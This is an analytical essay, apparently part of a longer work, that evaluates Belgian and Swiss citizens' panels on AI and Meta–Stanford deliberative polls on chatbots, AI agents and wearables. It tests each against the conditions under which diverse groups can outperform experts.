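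Even so, the panel was somewhat better educated than the organisers had planned. Ten members (17%) had no more than a lower secondary education, against a target of 22%, and 28 (47%) had higher education, against a target of 41%.

The organisers gave young people extra seats, and 23 of the 60 members were between 16 and 24. They pointed out that 16-year-olds could vote in the European elections for the first time that year, and that children under 16 have no say in politics at all. This is an argument from fairness. The extra young members may help the panel find solutions, since many of them know from school how pupils use chatbots, but they make the panel a worse guide to what Belgians in general want. Readers can't correct for this by reweighting the votes, because the organisers didn't publish them by age.

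The organisers asked the panel for a general vision of how AI should develop, because they feared that detailed technical advice would soon be out of date. They also excluded explanations of how AI works, because they considered the citizens' expertise "social and human, not technological". The first weekend therefore began with demonstrations of 15 applications in fields such as health, defence and job placement. Members wrote down their questions, and experts answered them the next day.

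The exclusion makes sense for some subjects. People can say how they would like to hear a diagnosis without understanding neural networks. But several passages in the final text depend on how the systems work. In the passage on defence, the members write that AI systems are rational and insensitive to emotions, and might therefore choose to stay out of a conflict. In the passage on Europe's position in the world, they warn that systems trained on foreign data may have absorbed foreign values. If training data can shape what a system favours, nobody can assume that a military system will weigh a conflict rationally. A member who had learned how training works might have noticed this inconsistency.

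The members chose themes before the second weekend, including work, education, climate, health, democracy and defence. That weekend they discussed the themes in subgroups, changing groups so that each person worked on several. For every theme they noted what would be desirable or undesirable. At the third weekend a group of experts criticised what the members had written, and the members revised it. On the last morning everybody could propose further changes, which the organisers either put into the text or added at the end. The experts' criticism made the citizens' panel a mixed group of laypeople and specialists rather than a purely random one.

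### Nine messages and the objections to them

The final text has nine messages, on work, education, the economy, research, the environment, deepfakes (convincing fake images or recordings made with AI), Europe's position in the world, global agreements and human control. Members could explain their position on each message before voting on whether to include it in the report. All nine passed almost unanimously. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union reports why some members objected or abstained, but gives no vote counts.

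The wording of the question weakens the evidence, because someone may be happy for a message to go into a report without being convinced that it is right. Conversely, one member agreed with the message about human control but abstained because he felt he had had very little chance to take part in the debate.

Unanimity was also easy to reach because many of the messages are broad. Few people would vote against the statement that AI should help workers without replacing them. Where the members went into detail, the text sometimes records a disagreement instead of settling it. For example, most of the passage on medicine defends the doctor's judgement, but it adds that some citizens think AI could make diagnoses more objective and compensate for doctors who work only with certain drug companies.

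Members doubted themselves most on the economy, and one asked whether their message about it belonged in the report yet. Another replied that the panel did not know enough to treat it as a separate point, and someone else found it logical that they had little to say, because they were less informed about it. In the message, the panel acknowledges that it had not arrived at a fully developed vision and proposes a separate panel on the subject. It still suggests taxing only the profits made from AI, considering a universal basic income, and helping several European companies to grow instead of one large one.

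The members deserve credit for the disclaimer, since people who know the limits of their knowledge are less likely to mistake a worse answer for a better one. But in Hong and Page's model, a solver who sees no improvement leaves the answer unchanged. The panel published its suggestions despite the disclaimer, so a reader should treat them as ideas to examine.

The environmental message, which supports the principle that the polluter pays, drew more specific objections. One member said the principle would be hard to apply and would mainly punish research and development, and he asked whether the polluter was the user or the developer. The final text proposes assessing each use of AI and fining the supplier if the use fails the test, but it doesn't explain why a supplier should pay for what its customers do.

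Another member asked why the panel wanted to penalise AI for its energy consumption and not other digital services. The example in the text supports his point because it is about online video, not AI. It compares the energy used by a video with 14 billion views to the yearly consumption of all households in Ghent.

Both objections are about means, so they are compatible with a shared standard. They also show that the search ended early. Two members had identified weaknesses in the text, but the panel adopted it the same afternoon because the programme was over.

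### Did anybody check what the members knew?

The Belgian organisers gave participants the same questionnaire at the start and the end, asking about attitudes to AI, trust in political institutions and confidence in citizens' panels. They did not test knowledge. Agreement that citizens chosen by lot can develop a vision on complex issues rose from 3.8 to 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, but this confidence could have risen just as much in a group that had learned nothing.

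The members write that some of them already had experience with AI, while others had none and learned a lot along the way. They also write that citizens have little information about the development of AI, and their first demand to politicians is to address this. These remarks are plausible, but they don't show whether members could tell a good proposal from a bad one by April. The experts who criticised the draft could judge this, but the organisers did not publish their comments.

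The organisers also recorded and transcribed several subgroups and part of the plenary discussions, to test whether software could summarise debates. Transcripts that identified the speakers would have been the best evidence on the diversity and aggregation conditions, because they would have shown who found which flaw and whether others built on it. But the organisers anonymised the discussions and did not keep them on the software after the test.

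### What two observers saw in Brussels

Petit and Oleart (2026) give a much less favourable account of the panel in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*. The two researchers, both at universities in Brussels, attended all three weekends, took notes in the plenary meetings and the French-speaking subgroups, and talked to organisers, moderators and members. They call the panel an example of citizenwashing, where an authority creates the illusion of involving the public without seriously considering its input.

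Part of their criticism concerns the question the members had to answer. The organisers assumed that AI would go on developing and asked how Europe should steer this, often with the suggestion that Europe was falling behind the United States and China. Members could hardly propose that Europe do without some uses of AI altogether. In terms of the theorem, the organisers had removed some possible answers before the search began, so the members could not find them.

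The choice of speakers raises a similar problem. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from universities, consultancies and business. Petit and Oleart criticise the absence of trade unions, digital rights groups and other critics from civil society, some of whom were arguing at the time that the AI Act protected human rights too weakly. They add that nobody discussed the badly paid workers, many in poor countries, whose labour AI systems depend on. The organisers' list of speakers and advisers supports the point about unions and rights groups. It includes two people from Microsoft, with a third on the oversight committee, and a representative of the technology industry's federation. It includes nobody from a trade union, although the panel's first message is about work.

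In another incident, after a talk on AI and defence, a member remarked that speakers often mentioned the war in Ukraine but not what Israel was doing to the Palestinians, although Israel was also using AI in warfare. A moderator cut the member off and called on somebody else. The expert later acknowledged the point briefly. The final text says that AI could help armies hit their targets more accurately and so avoid collateral damage, and it mentions no evidence to the contrary. The interruption may not have caused this omission, but the member was raising the subject on which the text is one-sided.

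The organisers also changed the list of speakers before the last weekend. According to Petit and Oleart, they were worried by how critical of AI the members had been and wanted to "re-balance" the discussion. If so, the organisers changed the information members received in response to the opinions they were forming, which makes it harder to interpret the members' more favourable view of AI at the end. The Belgian FPS Foreign Affairs' *Citizen's panel on AI issues* reports that the coordinator of the Belgian presidency praised the members at the closing event for a positive message that was free of fear.

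Other parts of the criticism are weaker. Petit and Oleart write that members received no initial briefing, whereas the organisers list four online information sessions before the first weekend. The two accounts may be compatible, because the organisers don't describe these sessions as an introduction to AI. The observers themselves mention a list of recommended books, films and series, including a book by the president of Microsoft and the television series *Black Mirror*, neither of which is a good substitute for a briefing.

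They are too harsh in also concluding that the panel's results largely repeated EU policy and paid little attention to the social and environmental effects of AI. One of the nine messages is entirely about the environment, and in another the members call monopolies a danger to democracy. The members also directly contradicted the AI Act on deepfakes. They were surprised to learn that the law treats deepfakes as a low risk, and wanted them in the high-risk category. The organisers clearly did not dictate the messages, although they could influence what the members heard.

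### The Swiss assembly

The Swiss panel met over two weekends in November 2025 at the EPFL AI Center in Lausanne. Demoscan, an association that runs panels chosen by lot, designed the procedure. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the recruitment in unusual detail.

The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses in the French-speaking part of the country. A letter invited people to fill in an online questionnaire about AI and say whether they would spend four days on the subject. Of the 734 people who replied, 177 volunteered. The organisers drew members from the volunteers by lot, weighting each person's chance of selection to bring the group close to its targets for age, sex, education and political position. When somebody declined, they drew a replacement in the same way until they had 40 members.

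| Group | People | University-level education | Political position 8 to 10 (0 = far left, 10 = far right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replied to the questionnaire | 734 | 44.0% | 11.2% |
| Volunteered for four days | 177 | 49.2% | 6.8% |
| Took part | 40 | 37.5% | 8.1% |

Volunteers were better educated than the other respondents and less often on the right. The weighted draw overcorrected the difference in education but only partly corrected the political one. The 8.1% in the last row is three people, so if one of them was quiet or ill, the discussion would have lacked much of what right-wing voters think about state regulation of AI.

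The organisers could not correct for characteristics they had not set targets for. They suspect that the technical subject discouraged people who felt unfamiliar with AI from replying, although 53% of respondents described themselves as not very or not at all familiar with it. The members were keen voters, mostly had jobs, and mostly lived in households with enough money. Very few were unemployed, although the assembly later wrote proposals about people who lose their jobs to AI.

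On the first day Marcel Salathé, a professor at EPFL and co-director of the AI Center, explained the history of AI, how it works, what resources it needs, and which open models and Swiss projects exist. The Swiss members, unlike the Belgians, were thus introduced to the technology itself. They then talked with two members of the national parliament, one from the Centre party and one from the Greens. On the second day they heard from Salathé again and from Olga Baranova of the association CH++. The organisers name no other speakers.

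Small groups then wrote down the issues that mattered most to them. After a plenary discussion and a preference vote, the assembly ended the first weekend with eight clusters of issues. Two weeks later each group had to choose the five most important clusters and give its reasons, and could propose merging closely related ones. The plenary merged some clusters and dropped one as a separate theme, though parts of it could still be used elsewhere. The organisers do not name the dropped cluster, so outsiders can't judge whether the assembly lost anything valuable.

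The five remaining issues were the role of the state, access and education, work, the origin of texts and images, and responsible practices. Each issue went to one group, which wrote objectives for it. On the fourth day the members drafted proposals to society and to policymakers. The plenary discussed all of them, voted where it had to choose, and kept two of each kind per issue. This should have made 20 proposals, the number on the cover, but the list has only 19 because the last issue has a single proposal to society. The French original of the EPFL AI Center's report, the only version whose wording the members approved, has the same gap.

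### How close the panels came to a relay search

Part of the last day in Lausanne closely resembled a relay search. Staff edited the proposals on a large screen while all 40 members watched. If one member objected to a phrase, the next speaker could work from the corrected version. This corresponds to Mina seeing draft 4 in the hospital example.

However, this stage probably produced little of the improvement. The organisers describe the changes on the screen as editorial adjustments, which suggests that they mostly concerned wording. The members also had little time, since they drafted, discussed and approved everything on one day. Even a four-hour plenary session would have left less than 13 minutes for each of the 19 proposals. The final proposals contain overlaps that a thorough revision would probably have removed. For example, the members proposed that associations, media and schools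 teach the public about AI and its effects, and under a different issue they proposed courses on the dangers of AI in and outside school.

So most of the substance came from groups of about eight people. If one resident in twenty has had a certain experience, a random group of 40 has an 87% chance of including someone who has had it, but a group of eight has only a 34% chance. Someone from another table could still point out the flaw in the plenary, but by then the assembly had only a few minutes to deal with it.

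The Belgian procedure was less transparent but allowed more rounds. Members changed subgroups, had a month between weekends to think, and revised their text after the experts had criticised it. Passing a theme from one subgroup to the next can work like a relay search if the newcomers may change what their predecessors wrote, but it is unclear from the organisers' description whether they could. The subgroups were also separated by language, French or Dutch, so ideas could pass between the two sides only in plenary meetings, through interpreters.

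Petit and Oleart mention that similar arguments and proposals came up on both sides of the language divide. This is encouraging if the two sides reached them independently. But both had watched the same demonstrations and heard many of the same experts, so the similarity may have come from the material. If the members had separately written down proposals before the first demonstration, these would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

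Neither the Belgian nor the Swiss organisers published successive drafts, so outsiders cannot trace any improvement from one member to the next. The contradiction about rational machines and the unanswered objections to the environmental message suggest that, in Belgium at least, some improvements never reached the text.

### Few members and few speakers

The Belgian organisers selected about one in twenty of the people who had signed up. The Swiss organisers had to take more than one in five of their volunteers, who made up only 2.5% of the people invited. With so few volunteers, meeting a target for one characteristic quickly makes it harder to meet a target for another. Jura, a small canton, supplied 20% of the members, which the organisers attributed to chance and refusals. Salathé hopes to extend the assembly to all of Switzerland's language regions, according to the EPFL AI Center's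 *AI, good servant, bad master*. This would enlarge the pool of volunteers but not the groups in which members draft their proposals.

The short list of speakers is a more serious weakness of the Swiss assembly. The members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and nothing suggests that Salathé misled them. But EPFL, which develops AI, provided the main introduction to the subject, and members who all start from one introduction may overlook the same things. In one of its proposals, the assembly asks the state for lasting funding of AI research and gives as examples EPFL, the other Swiss universities and Apertus, a Swiss language model that EPFL helped to build. The proposal may well be sound, but a speaker who wanted the money spent differently could have tested it, and the organisers name nobody in that role.

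The Belgian case shows that more than 40 experts can leave the same gap as four if most of them come from the same few professions. A panel on work and AI would probably have gained more from one trade unionist than from another consultant.

These observations lead to the following grades.

| Requirement | Belgium | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Shared standard | Partly met: members agreed on broad aims, and most objections were about means | Partly met: members approved common objectives but needed votes to settle trade-offs |
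| More than two answers | Partly met: members drafted freely, then voted yes or no on each message | Met: members could write, change and choose among several proposals |
| Capability condition | Not measured | Not measured |
| Diversity condition | Partly met: varied backgrounds, no record of approaches, no union or rights group among the speakers | Partly met: varied backgrounds, no record of approaches, four named speakers |
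| Pool-size condition | Partly met: a broad lottery, subgroups of unknown size | Partly met: few volunteers, drafting groups of about eight |
| Aggregation condition | Partly met: rotating groups and several revisions, but no published drafts | Partly met: common redrafting on a screen, but little time and no published drafts |

The grades for the shared standard are based on little evidence, especially in Switzerland. The organisers there held votes to settle disagreements but published neither the results nor the minority's reasons. In the exit survey, members rated their satisfaction with the final report at 10.4 out of 11 on average, but they could be satisfied with the report even if they had lost a vote on one of its 19 proposals.

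### What kind of conclusions did the panels reach?

The capability condition was not measured in either panel, but readers can examine the recommendations themselves, one kind of claim at a time.

| Panel | Conclusion | Kind of claim | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | AI will probably change about 60% of jobs and eliminate 7% | Forecast | Employment figures over the coming years |
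| Belgium | An eco-label would lead people to use AI more sparingly | Whether a policy would work | A trial in which only some users see the label |
| Belgium | The EU should treat deepfakes as a high risk | Whether a policy would work, and what people want | A legal analysis of what the change would require, and of whom |
| Belgium | A doctor should be involved in every medical decision that uses AI | What people want, and partly whether a policy would work | Surveys of patients, and error rates with and without a doctor |
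| Switzerland | A label with a digital signature should guarantee that a human made a work | Whether a policy would work | Attempts to get the label for a work made with AI |
| Switzerland | Providers whose AI causes lasting job losses should pay a tax | Whether a policy would work, and what is fair | A reliable way to establish which losses AI has caused |
| Switzerland | Authors should be able to forbid AI to use their work | What people want | A survey of authors and the public that states the costs |
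| Switzerland | The state should spend more on sports clubs, theatre and scouts to strengthen social contact | What people want, and whether a policy would work | A comparison of places with and without the extra money |

The panel's approval doesn't make the forecast about jobs more reliable. The members cite the International Monetary Fund as their source and say that specialists have no accurate forecast yet. Sixty people who accept a figure from the same source have not made sixty independent estimates, so the economists' own work is a better source for the figure.

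The proposals for new policies come closest to what the theorem is about, and the missing checks matter most here. The Swiss assembly wanted a label, such as "Swiss valid", that combines proof of human creation with a tamper-proof digital signature, perhaps on a blockchain (a shared record that is very hard to alter). A digital signature can show who signed a file and whether anybody has changed it since, but not whether the signer created it, because someone could sign a poem written by a chatbot. The assembly did not explain what might serve as proof of human creation, which is the hard part of the problem.

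An engineer would probably have raised this problem quickly. Salathé could have done so, but the organisers don't mention a stage like Belgium's, where experts commented on the proposals. The signature could still be useful as a record of who made the promise if a publisher required authors to declare how they worked and punished false declarations. As it stands, though, the proposal shows that a motivated group can approve a proposal with a serious gap, which is a reason not to assume that the capability condition was met.

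The tax on job losses has a weakness similar to the one the Belgian member found in the polluter-pays principle. A bank may close branches because of a chatbot, cheaper online banking or a merger, and somebody would have to decide which of these caused the job losses. Companies would also have a reason to describe their redundancies as something else. No objection is on record in this case. A member may have raised one, or all 40 may have overlooked the problem.

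The Belgian proposal on deepfakes is better informed, since the members knew how the AI Act treated deepfakes and gave reasons for disagreeing. It is less clear whether classing deepfakes as high-risk would help, because that status mainly creates duties for companies and organisations that supply or use a system professionally. It would do little about a teenager who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate, which is among the harms the members had in mind. They seem to have sensed this, because they also asked for quick penalties, an accessible procedure for victims and more resources for the police.

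The panels are more convincing on what people want. The Belgian members want to deal with a human being when they are ill or apply for a loan, and they want that person to take part in the decision from the start rather than just sign it at the end. The Swiss members want everyone to remain free not to use AI, and they reject a world in which it is everywhere. Technical expertise can't prove these preferences wrong. Members also need less knowledge of the technology to express them than to plan a label or a tax, although they should understand what they would be giving up, such as a faster or cheaper service.

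It is unclear how widely people outside the two panels share these wishes. The Swiss questionnaire allows a partial comparison, because 734 people answered it before the assembly met. When the EPFL AI Center asked them to name up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy, only 9% of their choices went to preventing unemployment and supporting workers, and 5% to equal access. The assembly made each of these one of its five main issues. Its members may have come to see work and access as more important after thinking about them. But the assembly could keep five issues while respondents could choose only two priorities, and no control group showed what other people would have chosen under the assembly's rules. To find out whether the wider public shares the assembly's concern about work, a government would have to ask a new sample to choose among the same eight clusters.

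## Meta's Community Forums and the 2025 industry forum on AI agents

A deliberative poll is better than a panel for finding out what a wider public thinks, because it has hundreds of participants instead of forty or sixty. The drawback is that participants discuss and rate proposals the organisers have written instead of writing their own.

### The October 2023 forum

On the last weekend of October 2023, people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should behave towards their users. Meta organised the event with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the results and treats the forum as four separate deliberations, because each country had its own sample and language.

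The polling firm YouGov first interviewed 16,344 members of its online panels, which people join voluntarily. A third were interested in taking part. The organisers invited most of the interested people and assigned the rest to a control group.

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed | 4,003 | 4,272 | 3,987 | 4,082 | 16,344 |
| Interested | 1,533 | 1,296 | 1,290 | 1,357 | 5,476 |
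| Invited | 1,061 | 1,005 | 940 | 968 | 3,974 |
| Took part | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 | 1,545 |
| Control group at the end | 362 | 236 | 272 | 238 | 1,108 |

Chang and colleagues report some of these figures inconsistently, but the differences are too small to matter. Their text lists 3,897 interviews in Spain and their table lists 3,987, and only the table's number fits the total of 16,344. The text also lists 399 German and 413 Spanish participants instead of 402 and 414, and the American control group has 238 members in one place and 244 in another.

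The agenda consisted of 38 proposals, each with arguments for and against, and participants received briefing materials in advance. They then talked by video in small groups, which Meta says have eight to ten members. Stanford's software ran the discussions without a human chair. It managed the queue of speakers, prompted people who had not spoken, intervened when somebody was uncivil and moved the group through the agenda. Near the end of each discussion, the group agreed on questions for a panel of experts with competing views, who answered them in a plenary session. An observer for Democracy Technologies thought the software needed improvement but saw enough substantive discussion to expect such platforms to last.

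Afterwards everybody answered the survey again, privately. For most proposals they gave a rating from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).

### What changed, and what the control group adds

The clearest result concerns chatbots' use of past conversations. Support for using these conversations without telling the user fell in every country, including from 44% to 34% in the United States. Support for using them if the user knows and can delete the history rose in every country, to between 78% and 88%. Similarly, a majority in each country accepted chatbots that imitate people if the user is informed, but at most 24% did if the user is not.

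Participants disagreed more about how often a chatbot should remind people that it is a machine. None of the four options won a majority anywhere. Among Americans, support for a reminder with every reply fell from 34% to 19%, perhaps because the discussion made them think about how tiresome this would be.

Opinions can also change for reasons unrelated to a forum, such as a story in the news or the experience of answering the same survey twice. Chang and colleagues therefore subtract the change in the control group. If P₁ and P₂ are the participants' average ratings before and after, and C₁ and C₂ those of the controls, the effect of taking part is

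(P₂ − P₁) − (C₂ − C₁).

In Brazil, the participants' rating for the unannounced use of conversations fell by 1.06 points while the rating of the controls, who did not deliberate, rose by 0.09, which gives an effect of −1.15. In the United States, the participants' rating fell by almost as much, 0.97, but the controls' rating also fell, by 0.37, which is more than a third of the participants' change.

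The comparison covers 36 proposals in four countries, or 144 effects. Of these, 30 were statistically significant: 11 in Spain, 8 in Germany, 7 in Brazil and 4 in the United States. If the forum had changed nothing, chance would have produced about seven significant effects. So most of the 30 are probably real, but any single one may not be, especially in the United States, where chance would account for about two of the four. The results on past conversations are more reliable because the ratings moved in the same direction in all four countries. The effect was significant in Brazil, Spain and the United States, both for unannounced use and for use with notice and the right to delete.

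About half of the largest German effect comes from a change in the control group. The effect is just over one point, on whether chatbots should take their information primarily from organisations in the user's own country. The participants' rating rose by 0.48, while the control group's fell by 0.53 for no known reason. The two German groups also gave significantly different ratings to 13 of the 36 proposals before anybody had deliberated, when we would expect about two such differences by chance.

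One likely cause is that participants in Meta's forum had to do far more than controls. Only 39% of those invited attended the weekend forum, while 74% of the controls completed a second survey. Even if the organisers assigned people to the groups at random, which Chang and colleagues do not state, the people who remained at the end were no longer randomly divided.

### Whom the participants represent

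Chang and colleagues describe the participants as highly representative and the results as generalisable to each country's population. Part of their evidence is that participants and controls mostly held similar opinions at the start. But the controls had also volunteered for the forum, so the comparison can show that the people who turned up resembled others who had wanted to come, but it leaves out the two thirds of YouGov's respondents who were not interested. If those respondents also answered questions about the proposals in the first survey, their answers would make a much better test.

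The results are also weighted so that people from under-represented groups count for more. Only 26 of the 336 Brazilian participants, under 8%, had no more than a primary education. Weighting raises their share to almost 22%, so each of them counts nearly three times. This can correct an average without changing who was present in the discussions. If the organisers divided the Brazilians at random into groups of nine, about half of the groups had no member with so little schooling. People in those groups could not learn from the experience of a member who, for example, found a chatbot's long written answer difficult to read.

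Still, with about 400 people per country, the forum has a margin of error of roughly five percentage points before weighting, compared with about fifteen for a group of 40 like the Swiss assembly. Recruitment would have to be heavily biased for 78% support among participants to reflect only minority support among the public.

### What did participants know?

Stanford tested participants' knowledge with five multiple-choice questions before and after the event, whereas the Belgian and Swiss organisers did not test their members' knowledge. Stanford's results are the best evidence available on the capability condition. The briefing materials contained all the answers. The table gives the percentage of participants who answered correctly before and after.

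| Question | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A way of using AI chatbots | 39.8 → 45.2 | 40.2 → 45.1 | 59.8 → 63.0 | 69.1 → 76.0 |
| Challenges of using them | 23.1 → 26.3 | 30.8 → 43.4 | 33.4 → 46.6 | 51.2 → 63.4 |
| How they work | 38.2 → 36.5 | 43.9 → 49.4 | 40.5 → 46.8 | 29.5 → 37.3 |
| What "hallucinations" are | 25.3 → 32.7 | 39.5 → 60.0 | 29.1 → 45.5 | 34.0 → 49.6 |
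| What data language models train on | 22.9 → 27.3 | 27.7 → 41.3 | 12.9 → 21.2 | 19.5 → 24.4 |

Participants did learn something, as nineteen of the twenty scores rose. The largest gain in every country was on the question about hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as facts. In Germany, the share of correct answers to that question rose by more than 20 percentage points. "Don't know" answers to the questions with a single right answer became rarer as correct answers increased, so participants seem to have filled gaps in their knowledge more than they corrected false beliefs.

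The final scores were still low. After reading or watching the briefing, talking for a weekend and listening to experts, only 37.3% of American participants picked the right description of how chatbots work, and 24.4% knew what kind of data the models learn from. Across the five questions, Americans answered about half correctly on average, and Brazilians about a third.

It is harder to tell how far these scores are above guessing, because Chang and colleagues don't give the number of answer options. With four options, guessing would be right 25% of the time, and the Americans' final score on training data would be no better than that. But people who tick "don't know" aren't guessing, so a group's score can fall below 25% even if some of its members know the answer. Strict marking may also lower some scores. The question about challenges asked people to select all the answers that apply,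 so someone who knew most of them may still have been marked wrong.

The whole gain also can't be credited to the forum. Chang and colleagues report no knowledge scores for the control group, so some participants may have improved because they had seen the questions before or because the invitation made them curious. The share of Americans who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot also rose from 60% to 71% around the time of the event, and people learn things from using chatbots.

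Knowing such facts is also only indirect evidence that someone can recognise a better proposal. Someone who doesn't know what a language model is trained on may be quite sure they want to know whether they are talking to a machine, and learning about the training data would give them little reason to reconsider.

The fact matters a great deal for other proposals, such as one that would have chatbots cite only peer-reviewed research or discussions in major press outlets. People who know that a chatbot generates text from patterns in its training data will wonder whether it might invent a study to comply, but the instruction will seem easy to follow to anyone who thinks it looks up each answer in a library. About half of the Americans knew by the end what a hallucination is, and their opinions on the proposal deserve more weight. Reporting the ratings separately for those who answered correctly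 would show whether their opinions differ.

Agreement with a true statement is a poor substitute for such a test. After the forum, 69% of American participants agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data, but most of them must have been unable to say what that data is.

### The later forums

The next forum moved from chatbots to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. In October 2024, 887 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey took part, again in separate national deliberations. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025), from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports a control group of 1,033. Participants supported agents that remember earlier conversations, adapt to the user's culture and respond to emotional cues in a human-like way, according to the lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from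 Second Community Forum*. They were less comfortable with agents that complete tasks on their own if users cannot see what the agents are doing, according to *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute.

In November 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum on AI agents with 503 people from the United States and India, sponsored by Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Participants favoured agents for repetitive and low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. The lab's *People Shaping AI* adds that they became more open to risky uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent finalises an action.

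That condition shows the difference between a preference and a judgement about what works. The participants are a good source on whether people would like to approve a payment before an agent makes it. Whether approval prevents mistakes depends on how carefully users read the twentieth request of the day, which an experiment with real users could settle but a poll of people who have mostly never used an agent can't.

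Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants also wanted agents to ask them about their cultural norms instead of inferring them from their location or language. This is easier to accept at face value, because people know whether they mind an agent making such inferences.

The same month, Meta and Stanford held another forum, on AI wearables such as glasses with a camera and an AI assistant. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab published the American results in June 2026. They are based on 319 people and include knowledge scores that can be compared with those from 2023.

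The gains were again largest on terminology. The share who could describe frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, rose from 51% to 79%, and the share who knew what hallucinations are rose from 38% to 55%. Correct answers about how AI models learn rose from 40.0% to 47.2%. Correct answers about the data that language models use went from 12.0% to 13.4%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The lab concludes that deliberation clarified definitions but did not necessarily improve understanding of how AI works. More than half of the participants had used a chatbot built to answer questions about the briefing.

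The weak 2023 result on training data recurred in 2025, when most participants again could not answer a question about what these systems learn from, even after a briefing. Americans also scored lower on this subject before the 2025 forum than in 2023, although chatbots had become far more common. The wording of the question may have differed between the two years, and a strict marking rule could explain part of both results.

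The lab has announced another industry forum for 2026, with more companies and a broader range of topics. Its page *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* listed no results from that forum in May 2026, and none appear to have come out since.

### Large samples, but is there any search?

Unlike members in a relay search, who can change the answer, participants in a deliberative poll work from a fixed list of proposals. Participant i can change only their rating, rᵢ(x), of a proposal x, and the result is each proposal's average rating. If a participant thinks of a way to improve x, nobody can rate the improved version unless the organisers had already listed it.

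In the forum on wearables, participants rated three rules for AI glasses. The glasses could decide what to record, suggest a recording and ask for permission, or record only when the user tells them to. The last rule, full user control, won easily with 85.5% support. But in the discussions, participants noticed exceptions. Glasses that process everything could read signs and letters aloud to people with poor sight, who would otherwise have to give permission again and again. Glasses could also switch themselves on in an emergency. A group working on a draft could have written a fourth rule that gave users control except in such cases. That rule might have beaten the other three, but the final survey contained only the original versions.

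A fixed list also allows people to support proposals that conflict. In Brazil in 2023, 78% of participants wanted developers to train chatbots to limit conversations to friendly companionship and exclude romance. But 64% also thought users should be free to interact with chatbots in any way they want within the law, so at least 42% must have supported both. When another proposal explicitly mentioned romantic relationships, only 38% supported letting users do as they like. Anyone who had to write a single rule would have had to resolve this conflict.

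The American forum on wearables left a similar gap. Almost two thirds of participants opposed having no rules for AI glasses in public, but only 39% wanted governments to decide how people may use them there, and only 24% wanted companies to. A larger share, 68%, thought people should decide for themselves based on social norms. Participants may have wanted social norms to serve as the rules, which would be a coherent position, or they may have wanted rules but not from any of the available rule-makers. A panel could have asked its members which they meant before writing its recommendation.

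These polls do involve some search, though. Each participant revises an opinion after hearing other people's reasons, which is a kind of private search. Groups also send questions to the plenary session, so a doubt raised in one group can reach everybody through the experts' answer. Some proposals also come in improved versions. After the 2023 forum, between 74% and 84% of participants supported the use of past conversations if the user is informed. Support was three to seven points higher in every country when the proposal added the right to see and delete the history. Participants evidently recognised the improvement, at least by their own standards.

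But the organisers had made that improvement. The 2024 forum took up more specific trade-offs than the 2023 one, so each forum builds on the last to some extent, though a year later and with different people. Meta and Stanford decide which ideas carry over from one to the next. The participants are more like judges than problem solvers, and the diversity-beats-ability theorem doesn't cover how well a large number of people judge a list. Whether averaging their judgements cancels out their errors depends on separate conditions.

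Organisers could keep the format and add a search for better proposals. On the last afternoon, each small group could submit one amendment to a proposal, and all participants could then rate the original proposals and the amendments suggested by the most groups. This would resemble the tournament that Hong and Page tested, where members search separately and then adopt the best answer anyone has found. It would also produce a record of who found what, which even the two panels lack.

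### How the forums do on the checklist

The forums of 2023 and 2025 for which knowledge scores are public get the following grades.

| Requirement | Chatbots, 2023 | AI wearables, 2025 (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared standard | Partly met: wide agreement on informing users, lasting divisions over offensive content and romance | Partly met: wide agreement on user control, division over who should make rules for public places |
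| More than two answers | Partly met: several fixed proposals on each topic, no way to add or change one | Partly met: the same |
| Capability condition | Partly met at best: many learned the main terms, few knew what data the models learn from | Partly met at best: the same |
| Diversity condition | Partly met: varied backgrounds, no published record of approaches | Partly met: the same |
| Pool-size condition | Partly met: large national samples of volunteers, small discussion groups | Partly met: a national sample, small discussion groups |
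| Aggregation condition | Not met: nobody could improve a proposal | Not met: nobody could improve a proposal |

The grade for the shared standard needs explaining, because the organisers were not trying to meet this condition. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Who should make decisions regarding governance of a social media platform* explains that Community Forums deal with trade-offs on which people with different values may reasonably reach different conclusions. This choice makes sense for a company that wants to know what its users value, but it means that many of these questions have no best answer for a diverse group to find.

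The results confirm that some of the disagreement is about ends. In Germany, about 60% of men and 35% of women were willing to let chatbots be offensive in various circumstances, and a weekend of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. Among American participants, support for unrestricted and romantic uses was 20 to 40 percentage points higher for those under 45 than for those over 45, and much of that difference remained too. If the participants had disagreed only because they lacked information, the briefing and the experts should have brought them closer together.

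The total of 1,545 participants overstates the size of the pool, because they were split into between 150 and 200 separate conversations of eight to ten people. A Spaniard who had seen a relative become dependent on a chatbot could tell perhaps nine people about it, and the other 400 Spanish participants would hear of it only if the group turned it into a question for the experts.

### Who chose the questions

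*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's Community Forums as an initial step towards democratic governance of AI. Participants have more influence than ordinary users, who aren't consulted, but Meta decides what to ask participants and what to do with their answers.

In *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*, Malkin and Alnemr (2024) compare the circumstances in which Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned deliberative projects, and each project's purpose, remit and outcome. The remit is particularly important because a company can let participants say whatever they want and still limit what they can conclude.

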